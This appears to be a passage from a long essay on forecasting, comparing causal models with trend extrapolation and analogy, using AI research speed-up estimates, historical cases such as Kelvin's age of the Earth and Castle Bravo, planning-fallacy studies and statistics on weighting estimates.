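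The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi also says the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone. The estimate was 1.7 times in the document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, and the unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Outsiders who draw trend lines through public models may therefore notice a break only months after it happens.

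Other measurements show AI contributing much less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on a public project whose volunteers compete to train a small language model the fastest. They had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of skilled work, worth $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the time by about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. People became cheaper than the AI models once spending passed a threshold of at most $3,300. The test was hard because volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

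The technologist Ramez Naam makes a broader case against the trend lines in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. On real work, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predict, and the gap was widening. Naam's explanation is that benchmark tasks need clear goals and answers that a program can check, while real research is messier. Lee had similarly warned in April that people at work often have to find out what needs doing and may disagree afterwards about whether anyone did it well.

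Naam's data and METR's report are compatible, since they measure different things at different companies. An assistant that handles short pieces of work can speed up a whole laboratory without being able to finish a long project alone. The speed-up may continue if better assistance is enough to sustain it. But if further acceleration requires AI to run projects by itself, the slow growth on real work in Naam's data is a better guide to the future than METR's report, and the speed-up may level off.

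### Building the feedback into the model

The AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to model the causes of the trend rather than simply extend it. Its forecast for the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, started from METR's time horizons. In one version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and AI's help with research speeds up progress further. A later model represents the research itself, with separate quantities for computing power, coding work and the judgement needed to choose good experiments.

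A simple calculation shows how such a model differs from a trend line. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take:

D × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

If the horizon again starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and D is four months, it reaches a month's work after 13 months, compared with 15 on the plain trend, and a year's work after 22 months, compared with 30. It becomes infinite after 40 months, in June 2029. The two curves stay close for the first year and then separate quickly, so a forecaster who waits until the data fit one clearly better than the other will have little time left to act.

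The model is more detailed but still depends on the trend, because it uses METR's horizons to set its starting point. Nobody has directly measured how much research speeds up when AI supplies better judgement. A causal model can at least include whatever would slow the process down, such as the wait for experiments. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

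Zvi calculates that the research speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but Naam finds that OpenAI's systems can complete only much shorter real-world tasks than the scenario predicted. The scenario assumed that AI would need to handle long tasks before it could speed up research this much, but at Anthropic the speed-up seems to have come first.

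## How the two methods have done where the answer is known

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, could hardly think of a historical case where a causal argument conflicted with an extrapolated trend. The next day he suggested one, the first molecule that copied itself. Until then the universe had contained only things that form by accident and last a while, such as stars, so no earlier trend pointed to life. He thought only a causal model could have predicted what followed, but doubted that he would have predicted it himself, because he might have expected the molecule to fill its tidal pool and stop.

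Nobody was there to make that forecast. There are better cases, in which people wrote down their numbers beforehand.

### A cooling planet

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth from its heat. Miners knew that rock gets warmer with depth. Kelvin assumed that the Earth had started at about 3,900 degrees Celsius and had been losing heat through solid rock ever since. The longer such a body cools, the more gradually its temperature rises with depth, so the present rise gives the age:

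age = T² ÷ (π × κ × G²)

T is the starting temperature, G is the rise per metre of depth (0.0365 degrees), and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock (37 square metres a year). The result is an age of 98 million years. Kelvin allowed for a range of 20 to 400 million, and by 1897 he had narrowed the range to 20 to 40 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, 46 times his first figure.

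Kelvin's equation is correct for a solid ball. But the hot rock of the Earth's mantle flows very slowly and brings up heat from great depths, so the temperature near the surface keeps rising steeply with depth for far longer than it would in a solid ball. Kelvin's former assistant John Perry came close to this explanation in 1895, when he showed that the Earth could be two or three billion years old if its interior carried heat better than its crust. Adding the heat from radioactivity, which physicists discovered a year later, to Kelvin's solid ball would have changed his answer only modestly, though popular accounts usually give it as the reason he was wrong.

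An analogy had done much worse. The French naturalist Buffon heated iron balls between half an inch and five inches across and timed how long they took to cool. The time rose roughly in proportion to the diameter. He extended this rule to a ball the size of the Earth, adjusted for other materials, and in 1778 published an age of about 75,000 years, which is 60,000 times too low. The narrow-band objection applies exactly, because all of Buffon's balls were too small to show that a planet cools differently. A small iron ball cools as fast as its surface can shed heat, so the time is proportional to the diameter. In a solid planet, cooling is limited by how fast heat reaches the surface, and the time is proportional to the diameter squared.

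In 1859 Charles Darwin estimated how long the Weald, a valley in southern England, took to erode by comparing it with sea cliffs. He supposed that cliffs retreat by an inch a century, which gave 300 million years for the valley's erosion alone. This implied an older Earth than Kelvin's estimate did, which was closer to the truth, but it rested on a bad estimate of the erosion. The chalk that once covered the valley is less than about 100 million years old, so Darwin's figure was at least three times too high.

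### Bombs and bridges

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, the energy of six million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers treated the other form, lithium-7, as inert, although it made up about 60% of the lithium. But the fast neutrons of the explosion split lithium-7 too, producing more tritium and releasing a neutron each time. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

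The closest comparison was Ivy Mike, a 1952 device that had released 10.4 megatons. Someone who used that figure as the estimate for Bravo would have come closer than the designers did. But Mike burned liquid deuterium and contained no lithium fuel, so the estimate's accuracy would have been luck. Mike also weighed about seven times as much as the Bravo device, and adjusting for weight gives only 1.5 megatons.

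Two later tests in the same series show that a correction by analogy works when the new case shares the cause of the earlier error. Multiplying the designers' original figure for Castle Romeo by 2.5, the size of the error on Bravo, gives 10 megatons, and the bomb released 11. Romeo shared Bravo's overlooked cause, since more than nine tenths of its lithium was lithium-7. For Castle Koon, the same correction gives 2.5 megatons, which is further from the actual yield than the original forecast. Koon released only 0.11 megatons because of a different fault, in which neutrons from its first stage heated the second too early.

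The first atomic bomb, in July 1945, had also released more energy than its designers expected. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, bet on 8 kilotons in the staff's pool, and the yield was about 21. His estimate was off by a factor of about 2.6, slightly worse than the error on Bravo but much closer than any extrapolation from earlier explosives would have been. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that over about a thousand years explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

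| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate by analogy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the Earth | 98 million years | 75,000 years, from iron balls | 4.5 billion years |
| First atomic bomb, power relative to TNT | 1,700 times | about 2 times, from earlier explosives | 4,500 times |
| Castle Bravo | 6 megatons | 10.4 megatons, from Ivy Mike | 15 megatons |
| Castle Romeo | 4 megatons | 10 megatons, from Bravo's error | 11 megatons |
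| Castle Koon | 1 megaton | 2.5 megatons, from Bravo's error | 0.11 megatons |

Calculation was much more accurate than analogy for the George Washington Bridge in New York. The bridge opened in 1931 with a main span of 1,067 metres, when the longest span in the world was 564. The record had grown by only about 1.7 metres a year since the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883, and at that rate it would have taken about 300 more years to reach 1,067. Long suspension bridges normally had deep trusses to stiffen the deck, but the engineers left them out because a new theory implied that the weight of so large a bridge would keep it steady. An engineer who copied the proportions of earlier bridges would have paid for much unnecessary steel. The bridge carried traffic without the trusses for three decades, until its owners added a second deck.

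Engineers then used the same theory to design the much narrower and lighter Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State. They allowed for the steady push of the wind but not for the way moving air can make a flexible deck twist further with each swing. The bridge collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour. This time, copying the old proportions would have worked better.

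These few cases are a poor sample because they are the ones people remember. Kelvin and Bravo are famous because the experts were wrong. Koon's designers were wrong by a larger factor than Bravo's, but few people outside the history of weapons have heard of that test. Successes get even less attention, as when engineers check a new computer chip by calculation before anyone manufactures it and the chip then works.

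### Students and their deadlines

Psychologists have better samples, though of more ordinary things. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked university students when they would finish various tasks and then checked when they did.

| Task | Students | Predicted | Actual | Done by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 37 | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 30% |
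| Coursework | 97 | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 37% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 78 | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 43% |
| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 78 | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 44% |
| Computer assignment, no reminder of the past | 41 | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% |
| Same, after recalling past assignments | 42 | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% |
| Same, after linking them to this one | 40 | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% |

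The average times leave out students who had not finished when the researchers stopped checking. Even when the thesis students assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days, which was still a week too few. Of the remarks made by students who thought aloud, 71% were about plans for the project and 7% were about past experience.

The computer assignment was a randomized experiment with three conditions. Remembering past assignments alone barely reduced students' optimism. The optimism disappeared only when students also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen. This is the paper's best evidence for the outside view, but it is limited because the predictions were no more accurate. The average error was 1.9 days in the group that did this and 1.8 days in the group with no reminder. The bias disappeared because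 students were now too pessimistic about as often as they were too optimistic.

A pure outside view would have been even less accurate than the students' optimistic predictions. The students said they typically finished 1.3 days before a deadline. Half had a one-week deadline and half had two weeks, so predictions from habit alone would have been 5.7 and 12.7 days. They actually took 4.3 and 9.1 days, which makes those predictions about two and a half days too late on average. Buehler and colleagues wrote that students were justified in being more optimistic than their history implied. In their last study, people predicting when somebody else would finish relied more on the past and overestimated the time.

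Other experiments favored past habits. *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. It also describes Christmas shoppers who had to plan where, when and how they would shop. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while shoppers who made no such plan expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Planning in more detail made the forecast less accurate, so a model with more steps is not necessarily a better one.

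### Budgets for railways

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure for budgeting. He compares the predicted and actual costs of past projects, then adds a percentage to the new estimate, depending on how much risk of an overrun the client will accept. The procedure simplifies a method that *Planning for the planning fallacy* attributes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo.

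In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues published figures for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded estimates by 28% on average. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Under British guidance from 2004, based on data of this kind, rail planners were to add 40% to their estimates for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for a four-in-five chance. An early application was to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a basic estimate of £255 million. A four-in-five chance required a budget of £400 million, but the promoters had allowed £320 million.

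The tram that Edinburgh opened in 2014 cost £776 million. It combined parts of two planned lines, so nobody can score the forecast exactly, but an allowance of 57% for overruns does not look too large. The same allowance would have been far too small for the Sydney Opera House. Buehler and colleagues report that the original estimate was $7 million and that a scaled-down building cost $102 million.

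Flyvbjerg's data show that project estimates are biased. They are weaker evidence of how accurate a corrected estimate is for any one project, since the correction adds the same percentage to every tram project, whether or not it goes smoothly. Some of the bias is deliberate, because promoters of a public project may quote a low price to win approval. Past overruns are a good guide to how much promoters underquote, but a researcher estimating the computation in a brain has no comparable incentive.

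### Choosing between analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested people on conflicts, where it is harder to choose a comparison than it is for one more student essay or railway. For *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), they collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices about what the parties to eight real conflicts would decide. The experts did little better than guessing. Confident forecasts were no more accurate than others. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary from INFORMS, a society of operations researchers, reports that 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28% accurate and 35 low-confidence ones 41%, though with so few forecasts the difference could easily be chance.

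Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, then had experts list similar past conflicts, rate how similar they were, and match their outcomes to the possible outcomes of a new conflict. An administrator derived the forecast from these answers, so the experts could not adjust it. Accuracy rose from 32% to 46%, and reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together made no difference to accuracy.

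This is the most direct evidence that careful analogies can beat unaided judgement. The 60% may overstate the benefit of analogies, because experts who can list several conflicts and have taken part in one may know more about conflicts. Unaided judgement was also a weak alternative, and the experiment did not include a first-principles estimate.

Role play comes a little closer. In an earlier study by Green, people acted out a conflict as the parties to it, and whatever they decided was the forecast. This is a model of the conflict, and it has the advantage that people can stand in for the people involved. INFORMS puts the reduction in error at 47%. Structured analogies cut the error from 68% to 54%, or by about a fifth. The two figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but role play seems to have done better than looking for a similar conflict.

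### Jumps in technology

Trends in technology are closer to the AI question than homework is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for *discontinuities*, points where progress leapt far ahead of its trend. It measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The investigation counted leaps of at least 10 years, called those of at least 100 years *large*, and called a leap *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

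They examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, in 20 of the trends. The discontinuities came from 63 separate events, but only ten events caused one that was both large and robust. Those ten include the first atomic bomb and the George Washington Bridge. Neither the ratings of chess programs nor AlexNet's 2012 success in image recognition showed a discontinuity of even ten years' progress.

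About a third of the trends, 12 of the 38, had a large and robust leap. That rate is much too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain one. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 "big" leaps among 50 technologies. Its author supposed that a third of them would pass AI Impacts' tests, or 4 in 50 (8%), and suspected that even this was too high. Shah's guess of one in twenty, in his argument with Bensinger about AI, was therefore a sensible starting point.

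But it is not obvious what the one-in-twenty figure should apply to. AI Impacts found 0.001 large, robust leaps per trend per year, and that 1.4% of new data points were such leaps. For a field that sets ten records a year, the first figure gives a 0.1% chance of a leap each year and the second gives 13%. The definition also fits AI badly, because AI could change the world abruptly with a far smaller leap than the definition requires. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a ten-year leap means 30 doublings at once, a roughly billionfold increase.

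The shape of the trend matters too, as it did for Hanson's growth modes. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But ships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that rises towards infinity, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

Some leaps were foreseeable with a little physics. Until 1957 the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane, and the record of crossing speeds gave no sign of a change. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cover that distance only if it starts out at about 7,000 knots. Grace points out that anyone tracking improvements in rocket speed could have predicted that the crossing record would jump as soon as a rocket could reach the other side. This is one of the cases Yudkowsky was looking for, in which the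 two methods disagree, and the causal argument gives the better prediction, at least in hindsight.

First principles did worse than extrapolation from the past trend in the case of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists took the standard theory of 1957 to mean that no material could superconduct at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. The record temperature was 23 degrees in 1973 and had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, a rate at which it would have passed 30 around 1990. A new kind of material reached about 30 in 1986, and another passed 90 the following year. The trend gave far too low a figure, but it allowed for temperatures that physicists thought the theory ruled out.

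### From homework to AI

Yudkowsky had doubted for years that the planning studies could support forecasts about AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, he argued that an outside view needs past cases that are almost interchangeable, like repeated tosses of a coin. He did not count an analogy to one earlier event as an outside view. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing had no such requirement.

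The experiments don't settle this, but they make Yudkowsky's condition look reasonable. The computer assignment was about as ordinary as student tasks get, and predictions based on past habit still gave the wrong day. In *The Outside View's Domain*, Phaecrinon imagines a man who always finishes his Christmas shopping a day early and therefore expects to finish writing a textbook a day early. This is obviously silly because textbooks have a record of their own, but there would have been no such record for the first textbook.

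People who apply the outside view to AI have to choose a reference class without that help. One blogger grouped the idea of a machine-led transformation with beliefs in a coming new world, none of which, he said, had come true. Hanson grouped the transformation with the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" and said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life. Hanson objected that he had engaged with many other arguments and that inside and outside views differ only in degree. His objection is fair, but no result from students or railways helps to choose among the three classes.

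Green and Armstrong's conflicts were less repetitive, but their experts chose from a short list of possible decisions, so even guessing gave the right answer fairly often. Someone estimating the computation for human-level AI has to choose among answers that span many powers of ten. There is no controlled record of first-principles estimates for such cases. Kokotajlo's study of flight and the olympiad bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano are each a single case. A fair test would need a list of calculations about new devices, each written down before anyone switched the device on and kept even if the calculation turned out to be uninteresting.

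## What evidence should decide which estimate to use

Someone with two conflicting estimates can decide between them partly by comparing their likely errors. An analogy's likely error grows the more the new system differs from the comparison case, while a causal model's likely error depends on how well people know its inputs. Anyone who can put rough figures on both errors can work out which estimate deserves more weight.

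### Why more cases may not help

Suppose that a quantity Q depends on several variables:

Q = F(P1, P2, …, Pm)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls this a determination rule and illustrates it with used cars. If year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine what a car is worth to a buyer, then two cars that match on all six are worth the same to her. If she knows what one is worth, she knows what the other is worth, even if she doesn't know how the six variables combine.

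Now suppose that every car she has seen had between 30,000 and 35,000 miles on it, and a dealer offers her one with 200,000. She can't tell from the prices she knows how the extra miles affect the car's value. The narrow-band objection applies only when a variable affects the quantity being estimated, hardly varies among the known cases, and has a very different value in the new one. If she had seen only red cars, she could still value a blue one fairly well, because colour makes little difference to the price.

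Statistics can show how much a narrow band matters. When someone fits a straight line to n cases, the typical error in its slope is:

standard error = σ ÷ (s × √n)

Here σ is the scatter of the cases around the line, and s is the standard deviation of the variable, a measure of how widely it varies. As s approaches zero, the error grows without limit. Halving s quadruples the number of cases needed for the same precision.

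When metabolic rate is plotted against body mass on logarithmic scales, the slope of the line is the exponent. Suppose that individuals scatter around the line by 0.1 powers of ten, or about 26%, and that a researcher wants a standard error of 0.02, which is small enough to tell an exponent of two thirds from one of three quarters. She would need about 3,300 adults spread evenly between 50 and 100 kilograms, but only 32 animals spread evenly between the masses of Schmidt-Nielsen's cat and Tusko.

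### The break-even distance

To compare the two methods, take a causal model that multiplies four independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of three. A factor of three is 0.48 powers of ten. Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add up, not the errors themselves:

√(4 × 0.477²) ≈ 0.95 powers of ten

The result is uncertain by a factor of nine.

The analogy starts from a known value and adjusts it for one variable that differs in the new case:

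new value = known value × (ratio of the variable)^a

If *a* is 0, the variable has no effect, and if it is 1, the quantity rises in proportion. A forecaster who considers every exponent between 0 and 1 equally likely should use the middle one, so a tenfold difference multiplies the known value by √10, or about 3.2. An exponent spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √12, or 0.29. For a difference of d powers of ten, the analogy's standard deviation is therefore 0.29 × d. It equals the model's when:

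d = 0.954 ÷ 0.289 ≈ 3.3

The break-even distance is about a 2,000-fold difference. The analogy is more accurate below it, and the causal model is more accurate above it.

There is seldom a reason to discard the worse estimate. The usual way to combine two estimates is *inverse-variance weighting*, which weights each by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. On a log scale, the combined estimate is the weighted average of the two logarithms, and its standard deviation is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights.

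| Difference in the variable | Standard deviation of the analogy | Share of weight on the analogy | Standard deviation of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.29 (factor of 1.9) | 92% | 0.28 (factor of 1.9) |
| 1,000-fold | 0.87 (factor of 7) | 55% | 0.64 (factor of 4.4) |
| 2,000-fold | 0.95 (factor of 9) | 50% | 0.67 (factor of 4.7) |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1.73 (factor of 54) | 23% | 0.84 (factor of 7) |

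For example, if the variable differs a millionfold, and the analogy gives 1,000 while the model gives 100,000, the combined estimate is about 34,000. The analogy still reduces the uncertainty from a factor of nine to a factor of seven.

If a forecaster carries the known value over without adjustment, the typical error doubles to 0.58 powers of ten for each power of ten of difference, and the break-even distance falls to 45-fold.

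### What the calculation assumes

The break-even distance depends heavily on how uncertain the inputs are. It is about 120-fold if each input is uncertain by a factor of two, and about 8 million-fold if each is uncertain by a factor of ten. Real models of AI are often closer to the second case. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation covers four powers of ten. If we read it as two standard deviations either side of the middle, this one input has a standard deviation of one power of ten, which is larger than the combined standard deviation of the four inputs in the example.

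The inputs also have to be independent. If one mistaken belief makes all four wrong in the same direction, their errors multiply to a factor of 81, and the break-even distance rises to a factor of about 4 million.

A more serious problem is that the model may leave out a cause, as the designers of Castle Bravo left out a reaction. We can allow for this by adding an error based on how far off similar models have been in the past. If this error is another factor of ten, the standard deviation rises to 1.4 and the break-even distance to about 60,000-fold.

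The analogy can also mislead, because the calculation assumes that the comparison case differs from the new one in only one relevant way. It therefore ignores differences like the cat's unusual tolerance of LSD. It also assumes that one exponent applies over the whole range. If the engineers who spend nine tenths of their time thinking and one tenth waiting think twice as fast, they work 1.8 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.86. Applying that exponent to engineers who think a million times faster would predict a 150,000-fold gain, but the waiting limits the gain to tenfold.

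But knowing something about causes can make an analogy much more accurate. If we know from physiology that the exponent is between two thirds and three quarters, even a millionfold difference in weight adds an error of only about 40%.

Finally, weighting by inverse variance is valid only if the two estimates have independent errors. Cotra's model uses the brain's computation as an input, so averaging it with another estimate based on the same number would make the result look more certain than it is. Averaging can also hide an underestimated error. At a tenfold difference in the variable, the two estimates in the example should usually be within a factor of ten of each other. If they are a thousandfold apart, at least one of them has a larger error than its maker thinks.

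### When a comparison is relevant

None of this helps a forecaster who has picked an irrelevant comparison case. The simplest way to judge relevance is to count similarities. John Stuart Mill held that if two things share nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they share any further one. But there is no natural way to count properties, and people who argue for an analogy list the similarities while their opponents list the differences. Barnett made this kind of complaint about the chimpanzee and the golden retriever.

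Greater similarity can make an analogy weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, which some people take as a sign that Mars could support life. Antarctica has more in common with Mars today than with Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are a better reason to expect life on Mars then than now.

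The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that a scientific analogy needs observable similarities, a causal link in the known case between those similarities and the property in question, and no essential difference between the two cases. Physicists developed the theory of heat by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. Hesse considered the comparison unacceptable once physicists found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

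Her conditions are somewhat too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. He correctly inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve. Which differences are essential also depends on what someone wants to infer.

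In Paul Bartha's later account, the person making an analogy must state what connects the known similarities to the property in question in the comparison case. Bartha calls this connection the *prior association*. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, which he calls the *potential for generalization*. A critic can then look only for differences that would break that connection.

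By this standard, the slogan that a network will think because it has neurons fails, since nobody had said what connects neurons to thought. Karnofsky's defence of estimates based on the brain's computation does better because he pointed to a connection, that the abilities of animals and machines rise with the computation they use. His critics could then argue about how far that connection extends.

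Bartha claims only that an analogy of this kind makes an idea worth investigating, not that it gives the idea a particular probability. Franklin used his list in the same way, ending it with "Let the experiment be made." Many analogies about AI can justify an experiment but not a numerical estimate.

Some philosophers doubt that any general standard will work. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) discusses John Norton's proposal that each analogy depends on a particular fact about the two cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that there were mountains. His inference was justified because light and shadow behave the same way on the moon as on Earth. Norton's proposal describes successful analogies well, but it is less useful when the shared fact is in dispute, as it is for brains and computers.

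### The reference-class problem

Even with statistics on many cases, a forecaster must still choose which class to put an event in, because the event's probability can change with the class. Philosophers usually treat this *reference-class problem* as a problem for frequency definitions of probability, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects versions of the other main theories, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. A forecaster therefore cannot avoid the problem just by calling the probability a personal judgement.

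It can be hard to choose between a large class of past cases and a smaller class that more closely resembles the new one. Suppose a builder has renovated 100 kitchens, four of them in houses more than a century old, and the times vary with a standard deviation of three weeks. He knows the average for all 100 to within about 0.3 weeks, but the average for the four old houses only to within 1.5 weeks. If his next kitchen is in an old house, the average for the four is the better prediction only if old houses take more than about a week and a half longer than the overall average. Four kitchens are too few to show whether they do.

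He can still decide if he knows that old houses have lead pipes and that replacing them takes two weeks, but the outside view was supposed to work without such knowledge of causes. The choice matters more for technological leaps, because the same data from AI Impacts gave a yearly chance of 0.1% or 13% depending on what counts as a case.

### The extrapolator's circle

If we need causal knowledge of the new case to trust a comparison, there seems to be a problem, because someone who already knew how the new case worked would not need the comparison. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's book on the subject, *Across the Boundaries*.

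Steel rejects the assumption that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, because this makes extrapolation easiest when people know least. For example, a researcher who has never looked for differences between rats and humans has no specific reason to doubt that a result in rats carries over to humans.

Steel's solution is to compare a process at the stages where differences are most likely to matter. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds that grow on food. They cause cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but exposure might not be the cause, and nobody could ethically feed people the poison to find out. So researchers needed to know whether humans are more like rats or mice.

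The researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. The first stage was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second stage, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, but rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also developed the same kind of mutation as cells in living rats. The rat was therefore the better comparison, and the researchers established this without observing the whole process in a person.

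They could also save effort by comparing a late stage of the process. If any important earlier difference would show up there, a match is evidence that the earlier stages match too. The poison bound to DNA less in rats than in humans, which suggests that its effect in humans is at least as strong as in rats. Trott cautions that comparing living rats with human cells in a dish could distort this result.

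AI forecasters can only partly follow this example, because human cells existed and human-level AI may not exist yet. They can compare stages in present systems, as neuroscientists do when they match a language model's representations with brain recordings. But this helps only if the important differences lie in those stages, and nobody knows where they lie in the case of thinking.

A process can also change after someone has compared it. Steel describes a village in Malaysia where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, both landowners and labourers were better off. But the landowners had to harvest quickly enough to plant the second crop, so they began to rent machines, and the labourers' wages fell. A study of the village in the first years would have been accurate but misleading, for the same reason the Phillips curve failed.

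### Reference class tennis

*The Outside View's Domain* gives signs for telling apart Yudkowsky's three kinds of problem, in which a precise calculation, a reference class or only a loose causal argument works best. Where engineers can trust detailed calculations, they routinely predict results with great precision. Where a reference class works best, people have done the same kind of task many times, and their predictions are imprecise and usually too optimistic. Disagreement about what the new thing resembles is a sign that neither method will work well, which leaves only a loose causal argument.

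In the dialogue, Plato replies that people trust engineers' calculations because similar calculations have succeeded before, so an outside view justifies the inside view. This suggests that a forecaster should ask for a method's track record, even when the object being forecast is new. Yudkowsky therefore needed to show such a record for loose causal arguments, but he had none to offer.

Yudkowsky defined "reference class tennis" by three features in a later exchange about Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI might be a tool that gives advice, as Google Maps does. First, there are many possible classes, and each person in the argument favours a different one. Second, the new thing differs more from the members of any class than those members differ from each other. Third, people cite their classes in a way that discourages further argument, for instance by insisting that things always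 turn out like this.

The second feature repeats the narrow-band objection, and a forecaster can often measure it by dividing the new case's distance from the class average by the spread within the class. The third, which concerns how people argue, causes problems. One reader objected that it makes the game irrational by definition, so anyone who uses a reference class carefully can deny that they are playing. Another suggested that Yudkowsky was playing too, with a class of things that people understand best by ignoring how similar things turned out. Yudkowsky replied that bald is not a hair colour, but the reader had a point, because refusing to use precedents is also a policy, and we can ask how well it has worked.

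Critics of AI forecasts make a broader version of this charge, which is that forecasters can dismiss any precedent by saying "AI is different". If someone points out that new technologies have always spread slowly, forecasters can reply that a superintelligence would find a way around the delays. If today's systems behave well, they can reply that future ones will not be like them. Evidence does not support a belief if no past case or present system can count against it.

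It is fair to object to the claim that AI will be different when the difference is vague. The objection is much weaker when someone names a variable, gives its value in the known cases and the new one, and explains what it affects. Unlike "AI will be different", the claim that "AI researchers will think faster, so research will speed up as they do more of it" could be shown to be false, and METR's study at Anthropic was a test of it. When the difference is specific, precedents it doesn't affect still apply. For example, faster thinking is no reason to ignore how long it has taken to build power stations, unless someone can show that thinking was what took the time.

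### Tests a forecaster can use

A method should explain the differences among known cases. Anyone could have checked Kleiber's rule on cats and people before using it to dose an elephant. Between cats and people, which differ 27-fold in weight, the rule is off by a factor of 15, or 1.2 powers of ten. The formula for an unknown exponent predicts an error of about 0.4 powers of ten. When a test on known cases gives a larger error than theory predicts, the forecaster should use the larger error.

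Causal models need the same test, on cases their makers did not use to build them. Getting one case right is not enough. Cannell's model of wires matched real chips at about 1 volt but was wrong by a factor of 15 at 0.1 volts. A theory that correctly predicts cancer in rats is more convincing if it also explains why mice do not develop it.

Agreement between several analogies is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. If n analogies each have a standard deviation of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average is:

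σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

Averaging six analogies with unrelated errors reduces the error by 59% compared with using one. If the errors have a correlation of one half, the reduction is only 24%, and even an unlimited number of analogies would reduce the error by no more than 29%. In Tusko's case, the estimates from the cat and the macaque agreed with each other but not with the estimate from the human. A forecaster can check whether analogies are independent by asking whether they differ in the disputed variable. Comparisons with ten species of mammal are not independent evidence about machines if the dispute is over what happens when a mind is not made of neurons.

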